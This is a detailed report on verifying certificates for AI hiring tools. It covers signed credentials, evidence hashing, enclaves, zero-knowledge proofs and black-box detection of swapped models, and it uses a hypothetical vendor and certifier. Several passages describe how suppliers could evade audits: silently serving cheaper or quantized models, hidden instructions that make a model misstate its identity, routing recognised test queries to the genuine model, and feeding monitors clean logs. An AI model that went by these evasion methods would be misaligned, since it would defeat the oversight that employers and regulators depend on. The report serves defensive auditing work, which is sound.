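People will usually see a formatted page rather than the credential's fields. The issuer can host the template for that page online, and UN/CEFACT's *Verifiable Credentials* recommends including the template's hash in the credential. Without the hash, whoever controls the host could change how a signed certificate looks, for example by hiding that it excludes model training, and the signature would still be valid.

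### Was the certifier entitled to sign?

Anyone, including HireRank, can create a key pair and sign a credential certifying HireRank. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Conformity Assessment Policy and Credential Profile* treats a credential as a first-party declaration if its issuer is also its holder. But comparing the issuer's and holder's names won't expose a sham certifier that HireRank has set up under another name.

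The authorisation field doesn't solve this either, because CertCo fills it in. UN/CEFACT calls it an unverified claim until the reader has followed the link to the proof. That proof can be a page on the accreditation body's website or a signed credential, as described in UN/CEFACT's *Digital Identity Anchor*. The accreditation body issues this second credential about CertCo. It connects CertCo's signing identifier to CertCo's entry in the accreditation body's register and states the scope of CertCo's role. If CertCo is accredited only for information security, the employer's software can detect that the data protection certificate falls outside that scope.

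The software must still confirm that the accreditation body is real. It could look for a third credential about the accreditation body, but the chain has to end with someone the employer trusts without further proof. UN/CEFACT wants the UN to maintain a list of trusted registrars so that each verifier doesn't have to compile its own. However, UN/CEFACT's *Implementation Registers Architecture* includes registers for software vendors and owners of certification schemes but not for certifiers, and the guidance on accreditation registers is still to be written.

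The rules on who may sign these identity credentials are unsettled too. UN/CEFACT's draft *Digital Identity Anchor Legal Meaning and Data Structures* allows only authorities with a legal power to register, certify or attest identity to sign them. A state-appointed accreditation body in the EU might meet that condition, but an accreditor whose authority comes from contracts might not.

Other projects use similar chains. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials for Recognition v0.9* (2026) provides a general format for stating who is known to perform an action such as issuing credentials. According to EBSI's *Root Trusted Accreditation Organisation*, a top-level organisation in the EU's blockchain infrastructure can accredit issuers, accredit other organisations that do the same, and revoke these accreditations. At a meeting of the UN/CEFACT group in August 2026, Phil Archer, who reported on W3C's work,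 said the hard part had been governance, such as who may sign and revoke, rather than the technology.

CertSearch already checks the certifier's accreditation without signatures. The advantage of a signed chain is that the vendor can show it privately. A German company that doesn't want its AI certificate in an international database could use the chain to prove to a customer that the certificate is genuine and that its issuer was accredited.

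### What the hash of an audit report proves

CertCo's audit report may describe HireRank's security weaknesses, so neither company wants to publish it. The hash lets CertCo commit itself publicly to one version of the report without revealing it. A regulator that later receives a copy makes a simple comparison:

**SHA-256(file received) = hashDigest in the credential**

SHA-256 is a public method that turns a file of any length into one of 2²⁵⁶ possible values (a 78-digit number), called a hash. No publicly known method can produce a second file with the same hash in a practical amount of time. If the hash of the regulator's file matches the one CertCo signed, the regulator has the same file CertCo used, so neither HireRank nor CertCo can have removed an unfavorable finding or added a missed test after CertCo signed.

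If the hashes don't match, someone may have tampered with the report. But opening a PDF and saving it again can also change the hash, even if every word is the same, and encrypting the file changes it too. UN/CEFACT defines the value as the hash of the file at the link, so if that file is encrypted, a regulator that receives a readable copy by email may have no hash to compare it with. CertCo should state which version it hashed and keep that version.

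A matching hash shows that a report has not changed, but gives no assurance that it is true. If an auditor invents an interview and CertCo hashes the report, the hash will still match. Hashing would not have exposed the kind of fabricated report that Delve's accuser describes.

The hash also protects only what is in the file. If CertCo hashes its report but not the interview notes and test results behind it, it could still rewrite those before an inspection. UN/CEFACT therefore recommends a hash of the whole set of evidence files.

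A signature also does not prove when a credential was issued or, as UN/CEFACT notes, that the verifier has seen everything the issuer published. CertCo could sign a credential today and date it last year, or issue two credentials with different reports and show the regulator only one. A public log that issuers can add to but not delete from would make both tricks harder. It could also supply the outside witnesses that Ghanem and Al-Bander look for when they grade audit evidence, but UN/CEFACT leaves such logs optional.

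A hash can leak a secret if the file is short and predictable. Suppose an evidence file consists of a standard sentence and one impact ratio between 0.00 and 1.00. An outsider could write all 101 possible versions, hash each one and see which matches the original hash. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing prevents this.

Finally, someone has to keep the files and keys available. A provider's ten-year duty under the AI Act may outlast its certifier. If CertCo closed and let its web domain expire, employers could no longer fetch its public key from there, and a new owner of the domain could publish a different one. UN/CEFACT advises issuers to keep everything needed to check a credential retrievable for its intended lifetime, but leaves the method to them.

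### How far this has got

No certifier appears to have issued a credential of this kind for an AI system or agent. Even outside AI, use is at an early stage. UN/CEFACT planned to release version 1.0 of its protocol in June 2025. A public review ended in July 2026, and the version under development is still described as suitable only for pilots before real use. UN/CEFACT's early *Implementation Register* listed two certifiers, one for structural steel and one for copper, both as "planned". RBTP's *Digital Conformity Credential* describes supply-chain pilots with members of the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group.

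An employer that wants to check HireRank's certificates today therefore has to search the registers. If it finds nothing, it can ask the certifier, which must provide information about a certificate on request under ISO/IEC 17021-1. In Germany, DAkkS expects the certifier to establish first that the person asking has a legitimate interest. An employer about to buy the tool should be able to show this easily, but a rejected applicant may have to argue that they have such an interest.

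## How can anyone tell that the running system is the one that was audited?

An employer that uses HireRank's tool sends CVs to HireRank's servers and gets scores back. The certificate names version 4.2, but the employer cannot see what the servers are running. HireRank may not know either, because if it rents its language model from another company through an API, that company can replace the model without telling anyone.

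Model suppliers have reasons to run a different model from the one that was audited. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a supplier can save money by running a smaller model than the one it advertises, or a "quantized" copy that stores the model's numbers less precisely. The supplier may also redirect requests to a different model when demand is high.

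### What makes up a version

A model's weights, or parameters, are only one part of a hosted system:

| Part | Example in HireRank's tool | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The fine-tuned language model, and the precision of its numbers | Alter any score |
| Code | The program that extracts text from CVs | Lose qualifications listed in a second column |
| System instructions | Hidden text that tells the model what to value | Penalise career breaks |
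| Retrieval sources | Job adverts and lists of skills that the tool looks up | Match applicants to the wrong job |
| Safety filters | A program that removes names before scoring | Let the model infer sex or ethnicity |
| Settings | The amount of randomness in the model's answers | Give the same CV different scores |

Suppose CertCo records only a hash of the weights. In June, HireRank adds a line to the system instructions telling the model to prefer applicants without gaps in employment. Parents who took leave now score lower, but the hash still matches.

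If CertCo instead hashed everything, including the job adverts, the hash would change whenever an employer posted a vacancy, and employers would soon ignore the warnings.

A workable compromise is to hash each part separately and combine the hashes of the parts that should stay fixed:

**Version hash = SHA-256(weights hash + code hash + instructions hash + filters hash + settings hash)**

Here "+" means joining the hashes end to end. CertCo could put this value in the credential and set rules for the job adverts, such as who may add them. If the version hash changed, the separate hashes would show which part had changed, but not whether the change matters in law.

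*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies a similar approach to language models. The provider commits to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts, sampling rule and several other components. But the design does not check whether information from outside tools is true, and a filter that runs on another model needs its own commitment.

### Signed model files and component inventories

Signing protects a model's files in the same way it protects a certificate. In April 2025, engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models. It handles models of any format or size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). The developer runs the tool on the model's files and publishes the resulting signature. Anyone who receives the files can check them against the signature and the signer's claimed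 identity, using the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. Signing mainly involves reading and hashing the files, so it should take little computation compared with running the model.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, extends the idea to records about how a developer built the model. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of the rest of the system. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published minimum contents for an AI SBOM, which supplement those of an ordinary software SBOM.

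With a signed model and an inventory, CertCo could check that the files it received for the audit were HireRank's and had not changed on the way. An employer would gain much less, because it never receives the files, and a signature on a file is not evidence that a server is using that file. The employer would have to trust HireRank to load the signed model and keep the inventory accurate.

### Secure hardware that reports what it is running

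In a secure enclave, even the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter the program. The chip that runs the enclave can sign a report of which program it loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to link an audit to later use of the model. With HireRank and CertCo in the roles, their design works like this:

1. An enclave starts from a published program and creates a key pair. The chip signs a report that identifies the program and the public key.
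2. CertCo and HireRank check the report. HireRank then encrypts its model for the enclave and CertCo encrypts its tests, so neither company sees the other's material.
3. The enclave runs the tests. It publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, test code and test data to the result.
4. In daily use, an enclave loads HireRank's model and stops if its hash differs from the published one.
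5. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the request, the model and the audit result.

This would answer the employer's question directly, but only for what the enclave measures. HireRank's instructions and filters would have to be inside the measured program, or HireRank could still change them unnoticed.

Everyone also has to trust the chip's maker and the published program. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a company blog post, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection its H100 chip offers. This matters if HireRank owns the servers, because the company under suspicion then has physical access to the chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' hardware so that each user can choose which one to trust, but a flaw in any maker's hardware could leak the model or the tests.

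The prototype was slow because its enclaves had no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run language models. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and each token cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave.

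Newer GPUs have their own secure modes, which slow the model much less. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion weights on one H100 with and without the secure mode. The secure mode cut throughput by 15% when the server handled one request at a time, and by 3% when it handled 64 at once. A busy commercial service would be closer to the second figure.

The prototype also shows how the audited model can differ from the one in use. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to fit it in the enclave, and it then answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a widely used knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. Their design lets a provider audit a compressed copy and serve the full model, with a signed record that the copy was made from the full model. The two may still behave differently, so CertCo should audit the version that employers will use.

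Companies already use hardware reports internally. noze describes a Google service in which a server receives its credentials only after its report matches Google's internal reference values. This protects Google against a tampered server, but an outsider would also need to know that the reference values describe the system an auditor examined.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets HireRank prove that a score came from a particular model without revealing the weights or trusting a chip maker. HireRank first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights but hides them. For each answer, it then proves that it knows weights *W* and a secret random number *r* that satisfy two equations:

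**C = commit(W, r)**
**y = model(W, x)**

The employer knows the commitment *C*, the CV *x* and the score *y*, while *W* and *r* stay secret. To audit the model, CertCo would choose test CVs after HireRank had published *C*, check a proof for each score and calculate the error rate. HireRank could later use the same *C* to prove that a live score came from the audited weights.

Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is expensive, because the prover has to turn every step of the model into equations over whole numbers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured several proof systems and collected published results for others. One of these, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), is designed for audits and proves how well a committed model performs on text that the auditor chooses. The times below come from different hardware and are only roughly comparable:

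| System | Weights in the model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, measured by Xia and colleagues | 7 billion | One of 32 layers, for 2,048 tokens | 48 seconds |
| zkLLM, reported by its developers | 13 billion | The whole model, for 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | The main operations in a 512-token test | 131 seconds |
| *FlashProve-Next*, by Song | 0.6 billion | A random sample of the work behind a response | 450 seconds |

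The first of these proofs took 249 times as long as running the layer itself. A start-up called Attestable reports a far better result, 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights, which would be fast enough for many live services. But noze found that the company had not named its proof system or published anything that would let outsiders repeat the test.

Cryptographic proofs are more practical for an audit than for daily use because they take so long to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one complete run of a 7-billion-weight model. At that speed, 500 test CVs would take about 54 hours, which a certifier could accept once a year, but an employer scoring 500 applicants a day could not keep up.

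The employer could ask for proofs of a random sample instead. Xia and colleagues discuss a version of this in which the provider commits to its computations as it goes and proves only some of them later. If a fraction *q* of the scores came from the wrong model and the employer checked *k* at random, then:

**P(catching at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ**

If *q* is 10% and the employer checks 30 scores, the chance is about 96%, and the proofs would take a little over three hours. HireRank must commit to all its scores before it learns which ones the employer will check.

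Other proofs need less computation but give weaker guarantees. The lightweight method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run and 12 milliseconds to verify a proof, because it checks only selected paths through the network. It reveals the weights on those paths, and its security depends partly on assumptions about how neural networks behave.

*FlashProve-Next* also checks a random sample of the computation, and it works with the ordinary number formats that most older proof systems replace with whole-number approximations. But at its default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response without failing the check. Song chose this threshold to catch providers who save money by running cheaper models. It is poorly suited to a CV-ranking tool, because a vendor that ran the full model and then changed only the token containing the score might pass. A threshold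 of 10% would require about 6.6 times as much checking and would still not guarantee catching a single altered token.

A proof is also only as reliable as the software that checks it. Xia and colleagues found that, in the version of zkLLM they tested, someone could alter the weights and the proof would still verify, so it could not show that the audited weights were the ones running. *Sable* (2026) describes another system, to which its designers added a check during development after discovering that a cheating prover could have passed off certain wrong values as correct. An employer would need experts to examine the proof system before relying on it.

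### Detecting a swapped model from its answers

If the supplier does not cooperate, an outsider can only send requests and study the replies. Simple tests of this kind do badly. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantized copy, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Asking a model what it is also fails, since a hidden instruction can make it give another name. A statistical comparison of answers lost almost all its power to detect a swap when the supplier substituted another model for only 20% of requests.

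Some suppliers also report the probability of each token, which is stronger evidence. But the auditor then needs its own copy of the model for comparison, and ordinary differences in hardware and software change the probabilities slightly.

Honest suppliers create a further problem, because they run the same weights with different settings and hidden instructions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it:

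**z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation**

The auditor first adjusts for the overall level of randomness, which affects all replies, and then counts the replies with *z* above 3. Too many such replies suggest that another model wrote some of them.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints (addresses where a supplier offers a model) that they classed as honest, and wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9% of the time. They then simulated suppliers that used a different model for 10% of requests. With 200 requests, the test caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for under $0.16 in API fees. An earlier method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), caught no swaps in the settings where they compared the two.

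The case most relevant to certificates, a supplier that keeps using the previous release, was the hardest to detect. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the test detected the older model at most 7% of the time, even when that model produced a quarter of the replies. But in 79% to 99% of audits, it flagged one endpoint that openly added its own instructions. The test can therefore detect some changed instructions, but cannot distinguish them from a changed model.

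The test also requires the model's weights, which rules out most outside checks of closed models. *KBF* (2026) avoids this requirement by comparing a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official API. In simulations, it detected 95% of resellers that swapped the model in 15% of requests, but it cannot check the official API. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a dishonest reseller may also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

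HireRank's fine-tuned model has no public copy to use as a reference. If HireRank agreed, CertCo could keep a copy from the audit and occasionally compare that copy's scores for new CVs with the live tool's scores. Made-up CVs that look like real applications would be harder for HireRank to recognise than a published set of test questions.

### What regulators ask for

Governments have endorsed component inventories, though mostly as guidance. The G7's list for AI is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis thinks it could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the list to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

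In July 2026, American and allied agencies also updated their general list of what a software inventory should contain, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The list covers AI software and hosted services. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* advises organisations that buy software to ask for an inventory. An employer could cite this guidance when it asks HireRank for one.

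A notified body's certificate must identify the AI system, and Croatia's data protection authority wants a product's version on its certificate. A version number would probably satisfy both, but it is weak evidence that the running system is the one that was audited, because the provider assigns the number and can forget to change it. Secure hardware has got no further than a pilot by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined. In the EU, a notified body can demand further evidence or tests from a provider. That power seems broad enough to cover hashes of each component, a signed hardware report or a zero-knowledge proof, though the body would need staff who can check them.

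## How long does an attestation last, and what is checked in between?

CertCo's certificate for HireRank's tool runs from 1 March 2026 to 28 February 2029. By the last year, HireRank may have replaced its language model several times. Somebody must repeat the full assessment by the expiry date at the latest. Until then, an employer depends on whatever CertCo checks, and the rules on these interim checks differ more than the validity periods do.

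### Validity periods

| Attestation | How long it lasts | Checks in between | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body's certificate under the AI Act | At most four years for Annex III systems, five for regulated products | "Periodic" audits, with no set interval | Re-assessment |
| GDPR certificate | At most three years | At least every 12 months in Ireland | Same conditions as the first time |
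| Accreditation of a GDPR certifier | At most five years | Monitoring by the accreditor | Same conditions as the first time |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Normally three years | A surveillance audit every year | Full recertification audit |
| SOC 2 report | No expiry date; covers one day (type 1) or a past period (type 2) | None | New examination |
| New York City bias audit | One year | None | New audit |

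The four- and five-year limits come from the European Commission's *Article 44*, an online text of the AI Act's rule on certificates. They apply only to certificates from notified bodies. HireRank assesses its own tool under the Act, so Article 44 sets no expiry date for its declaration of conformity.

A certificate can outlast the accreditation of the body that issued it. A data protection certifier whose accreditation runs until 2030 could issue a certificate in 2029 that runs until 2032. Ireland's data protection authority, the DPC (2020), therefore requires the contract between certifier and client to cover what happens to the client if the certifier loses its accreditation.

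A SOC 2 type 2 report is already out of date when a customer receives it, because it describes a period that has ended. The client chooses the length of that period, usually three to twelve months, according to the accountant DeKock (2024) in *What Should the Scope Period Be for My SOC 2 Type 2*. Companies new to SOC 2 often start with three months, and DeKock considers it best practice to follow this with a 12-month report every year. A company that orders a three-month report each year leaves the other nine months unexamined.

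A company can send customers a "bridge letter" about its controls to cover the time since its last report. Linford & Co's *What Are Bridge (aka Gap) Letters* notes that the letter does not replace the report and that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has set no requirements for it. In ISO/IEC terms, the letter is a first-party statement, even though it usually accompanies an auditor's report.

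### Surveillance and renewal of management certificates

ISO/IEC 17021-1, whose clauses NABCB reproduces, requires a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a recertification audit in the third. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision, and there must be at least one surveillance audit in each calendar year before the recertification year. Under these rules, a company certified in June 2026 could have its surveillance audits 16 months apart, in January 2027 and May 2028.

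Surveillance auditors visit the company but don't have to examine the whole management system. They must always check, among other things, internal audits, complaints, the correction of earlier faults, progress towards the company's objectives, and changes. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to adapt its surveillance to the risks of the client's AI systems and justify its choices. If HireRank replaced its language model in June, the auditors could ask for the bias test and the manager's approval for that release, but they wouldn't have to test the new model themselves.

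After a surveillance audit, the certifier can also keep the certificate in force on the audit team leader's judgment alone, without a decision by people outside the team, provided that the leader refers any major nonconformity to other staff and that colleagues monitor the surveillance reports. A lenient team leader's judgment therefore gets less scrutiny than it would if outsiders made the decision.

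Recertification is closer to the first audit. The auditors evaluate every requirement again and consider how the system has performed over the whole cycle. If the company or the law has changed significantly, they may need to repeat stage one, the review of documents and readiness. People outside the audit team again decide whether to grant certification.

If the company has a major nonconformity, the certifier must verify the correction before the old certificate expires, or the certificate lapses. The certifier can restore a lapsed certificate within six months by finishing the outstanding work. After six months, it must repeat at least the stage two audit. A company gains no extra time by renewing late, because the new expiry date still follows the old cycle.

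Some certifiers issue management system certificates that expire after one year, so that clients pay for the next audit and cannot misuse a three-year certificate. European Accreditation's *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) rejects this practice. The certificate must show when the three-year cycle ends, though it may also state that its validity depends on yearly surveillance.

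The rule makes certificates consistent, but a certificate dated 2026 to 2029 looks the same in 2028 whether or not the auditors came back in 2027. TRUSTe's seals had the same weakness. A buyer should ask for the date of the last surveillance audit.

### Surveillance of products and data processing

Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, surveillance is optional, and whoever designs the certification scheme decides whether to include it. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021), from an American accreditation body, obliges clients to make arrangements for surveillance only "if required". A checklist from Hong Kong's accreditation service, HKCAS (2024), allows a scheme to include surveillance of production, of the client's management system, or of both. A private "certified AI" scheme could include neither and still follow the standard, and nobody would then have to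 check the product again before the certificate expired.

GDPR certifiers also work under ISO/IEC 17065, but a data protection authority can remove the option to skip regular monitoring. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) requires checks at least every 12 months, and the certifier must document the monitoring period. The certifier must also send the DPC its draft approval before each renewal.

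For the periodic audits under Annex VII of the AI Act, the provider must let the notified body into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its AI systems, and must share all necessary information. According to the European Commission's text, the notified body gives the provider a report on each audit. It may also run further tests on the certified systems.

Annex VII does not state how often these audits must take place. Two notified bodies could therefore follow the Act while one visits every year and the other every two years, and a provider that prefers fewer visits has a reason to choose the second.

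The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended these audits to AI in regulated products, but the optional tests may not be available for those products. Annex VII allows the tests for systems that hold a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". Notified bodies issue that certificate under a paragraph that the Digital Omnibus did not extend to these products. A notified body that wants to test such a product during surveillance may have to rely on the product's own safety law.

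### How quickly a certificate ages

A simple model shows how much the interval between audits matters. Suppose that relevant changes to a system arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per year, and that auditors examine the whole system every *T* years. The probability that nothing has changed by time *t* after an audit is e^(−rt). The average of this probability over the interval is the expected share of time in which the running version is the one last audited:

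**Share = (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT)**

At four changes a year, moving from yearly to quarterly audits lowers *rT* from 4 to 1 and raises the share from about 25% to about 63%.

| Relevant changes per year | Audit every three years | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 63% | 88% | 96% |
| 4 | 8% | 25% | 63% | 85% |
| 12 | 3% | 8% | 32% | 63% |

The three-year column corresponds to a product certificate without surveillance. Auditors would have to visit about every 20 days to keep the share at 90% with four changes a year, and few companies would pay for that.

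The model also helps explain why yearly surveillance suits some objects better than others. If HireRank revises its risk procedures once a year and its hidden instructions every month, the version last checked in a yearly audit would still be current 63% of the time for the procedures but only 8% of the time for the instructions.

These figures assume that changes arrive independently and at a steady rate, that each audit is instantaneous and covers everything, and that HireRank never goes back to an audited version. Real surveillance audits cover only part of the system, so some parts may wait three years for another full examination.

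The assumption that CertCo schedules audits without regard to releases matters most. If HireRank released a new version every quarter and CertCo audited each one the next day, the share would be close to 100% instead of 63%, with the same four audits a year. If CertCo always audited the day before a release, the share would be close to zero. A certifier can therefore gain more by timing its audits well than by adding a few more.

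Some changes are also irrelevant. HireRank might make a page load faster or correct a spelling mistake in its help text, and neither would affect an applicant's score. If only one change in four is relevant, a company that makes 16 changes a year has an *r* of 4. Deciding which changes to count is the hard part, and the law has its own tests for this.

A certificate can also go out of date even when the system stays the same. Applicants may learn to write CVs that exploit the model, or employers may start using the tool for jobs it wasn't tested on. Brundage and colleagues include shifts in user behaviour among the changes that can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

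### Continuous auditing

Software could do some of the checking between visits. *AuditMAI* (2024), which proposes a framework for this, describes continuous AI auditing as automatic, periodic checks of controls and risks, an idea borrowed from financial auditing. It also reports that clear standards and automated methods are lacking, and predicts that human evaluation will remain crucial.

At HireRank, the work might divide like this:

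| Subject | What software could check | What a person would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Whether the hashes of the weights, code and instructions still match | Whether a change affects the certificate |
| Deletion of CVs | Whether any file is older than six months | Whether six months is a lawful period |
| Approval of releases | Whether two people approved each one | Whether the second person really reviewed it |
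| Bias | Impact ratios for recent applicants whose sex and race are known | Why a ratio fell, and what to do about it |
| Risk assessment | Whether somebody updated the file this year | Whether it covers the important risks |

Software works best where it is clear whether a rule has been met and the system already records the facts, but it is least useful for the judgements that matter most in an audit of a company's management.

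Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Suppose CertCo's software tests HireRank's impact ratios every week, and each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm because of random variation. If the results are independent from week to week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. CertCo could set a stricter threshold, but it would then take longer to notice a real problem.

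Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change more quickly. For developers of the most capable models, auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release, a training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour and settings. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, divides checks in a similar way and adds scheduled challenges to a system's controls. Its suggested intervals are illustrative, and it presents the benefit of allocating monitoring this way as a hypothesis.

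Brundage and colleagues also want certificates to state the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed it. CertCo could do this for HireRank by checking the version hash every hour and marking the certificate "under review" when the hash changed. Changes would then be noticed within an hour rather than after months, but CertCo would still need staff to do the reviews.

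Other industries have similar arrangements. In aviation, a company must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. But AI developers may update their systems far more often, and experts have not agreed on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger recertification.

### Who controls the monitoring tools?

Continuous auditing usually relies on data from the client's own systems, and often on the client's own tools, so critics can object that it weakens the auditor's independence. HireRank could leave a component out of the monitoring, learn which changes set off an alarm, or send CertCo a log from a clean copy of the tool while employers use a different one. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for audit evidence, a system's own record of its actions scores 0 out of 3, no matter how often the auditor receives it.

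The certifier cannot design its client's monitoring, because ISO/IEC 42006 bans certifiers from advising clients. For example, CertCo could not tell HireRank which monitoring software to install.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that auditors have always depended on their clients' records. HireRank can spend a week tidying its files before a yearly visit, but a continuous record gives it less chance to prepare. A false log also has to stay consistent with employers' records for months.

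This reply is convincing only if the auditor can test the data independently. Brundage and colleagues suggest taking random samples of logs, comparing private documents with public ones, and giving employees protected ways to report deception, possibly with a reward. They also want test environments where the company cannot see or influence the auditor's tests. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

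CertCo could apply the same idea cheaply by sending its own test CVs through an ordinary employer's account at random times and comparing the scores with HireRank's log. If a score were missing from the log or didn't match it, CertCo would know it could not rely on the monitoring data and would have grounds for a short-notice audit.

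## Which changes to a system require a new assessment?

If CertCo's monitoring shows that HireRank changed its hidden instructions, someone still has to decide whether the certificate remains valid. For high-risk systems in the EU, this depends on whether the change is a "substantial modification". American medical device law and EU data protection certification use different tests.

### The AI Act's definition

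Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change to a system already on the market or in use is a substantial modification if:

**the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, AND (it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements OR it modifies the intended purpose)**

The requirements include data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if the provider does not plan to sell the modified system to anyone else. HireRank would have to repeat its internal control assessment.

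The hardest word to interpret in the definition is "affects", because it could cover changes that only improve compliance. Suppose HireRank retrains its model without having planned to, and the tool becomes more accurate for every group of applicants. This affects its compliance with the accuracy requirement, but only for the better. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, traces the concept of substantial modification to older EU product law. The Commission's guide to that law, the Blue Guide, treats a changed product as new only if the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. Under that approach, HireRank's improvement would not be a substantial modification. This is probably the better reading, since the AI Act's preamble refers to the established product-law concept. However, the Blue Guide isn't binding, and the definition in Article 3(23) does not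 mention risk.

According to the Blue Guide, a manufacturer reassessing a modified product does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. If HireRank added video interviews, it would have to test them for accuracy and bias, but it could keep its old results for any part of the tool that works as before.

### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The definition of a substantial change also excludes planned changes, whether or not the system learns in use. HireRank should therefore be able to plan a quarterly retraining without a new assessment, even though its model stays fixed between releases.

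The Act does not state how precise a plan must be. A plan containing only the sentence "The model may change over time" would exempt almost any change. A useful plan would specify that HireRank retrains on the last twelve months of applications, tests the result on a fixed set of CVs, and releases it only if no group's error rate has risen by more than one percentage point. Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment, because a broad one leaves fewer later changes to reassess. The temptation to define it broadly is greatest for companies like HireRank, which write the plan, approve it and judge whether each change falls within it.

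Small changes can also add up. If ten updates each lower accuracy by half a point, none exceeds a one-point limit, but together they lower it by five points. Schnurr suggests that the authorities consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add work. Comparing every update with the version originally assessed is a safeguard that takes less work, and the third of these ten updates would then exceed the limit.

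Schnurr argues that routine updates should not require a new assessment, because providers might otherwise avoid improving their systems. The research programme behind the paper received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from this exemption. The argument is sound for bug fixes but weaker for retraining, which can help most applicants while harming a few.

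### Certified systems: the notified body decides

If a system has a notified body's certificate, Annex VII requires the provider to inform the notified body before making any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The provider must also report any such change that it discovers has already happened. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

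This duty covers more changes than the definition of substantial modification does, because a possible effect is enough to trigger it. It also has no exception for planned changes. A provider that follows its plan may therefore avoid a new assessment but still have to report each retraining. The notified body could agree with the provider at the start which updates it wants to examine, although Annex VII doesn't provide for such an agreement.

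### What the Commission has published

Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In November 2025, the Commission listed them as under preparation, along with separate guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain (the companies that supply, build and use a system). Schnurr was still waiting for both in June 2026, and neither appears to have been published since.

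In the meantime, Schnurr proposes that the guidelines list changes that do and don't qualify, and classify changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation. Organisational changes are easy to overlook. If an employer stopped having recruiters review the CVs that HireRank's tool ranks lowest, human oversight would be weaker, but every file and hash would stay the same.

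Schnurr also recommends borrowing from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products that defines substantial modification much as the AI Act does. Draft guidance on that law considers whether a software update creates new ways to attack a product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The European Commission has since announced practical guidance for manufacturers in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The draft's method of judging updates would transfer to AI better than its conclusions about particular updates, because an update that is harmless for security can still change who gets a job interview.

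### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 transfers the provider's obligations to a customer or other third party that does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract may allocate the obligations differently
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

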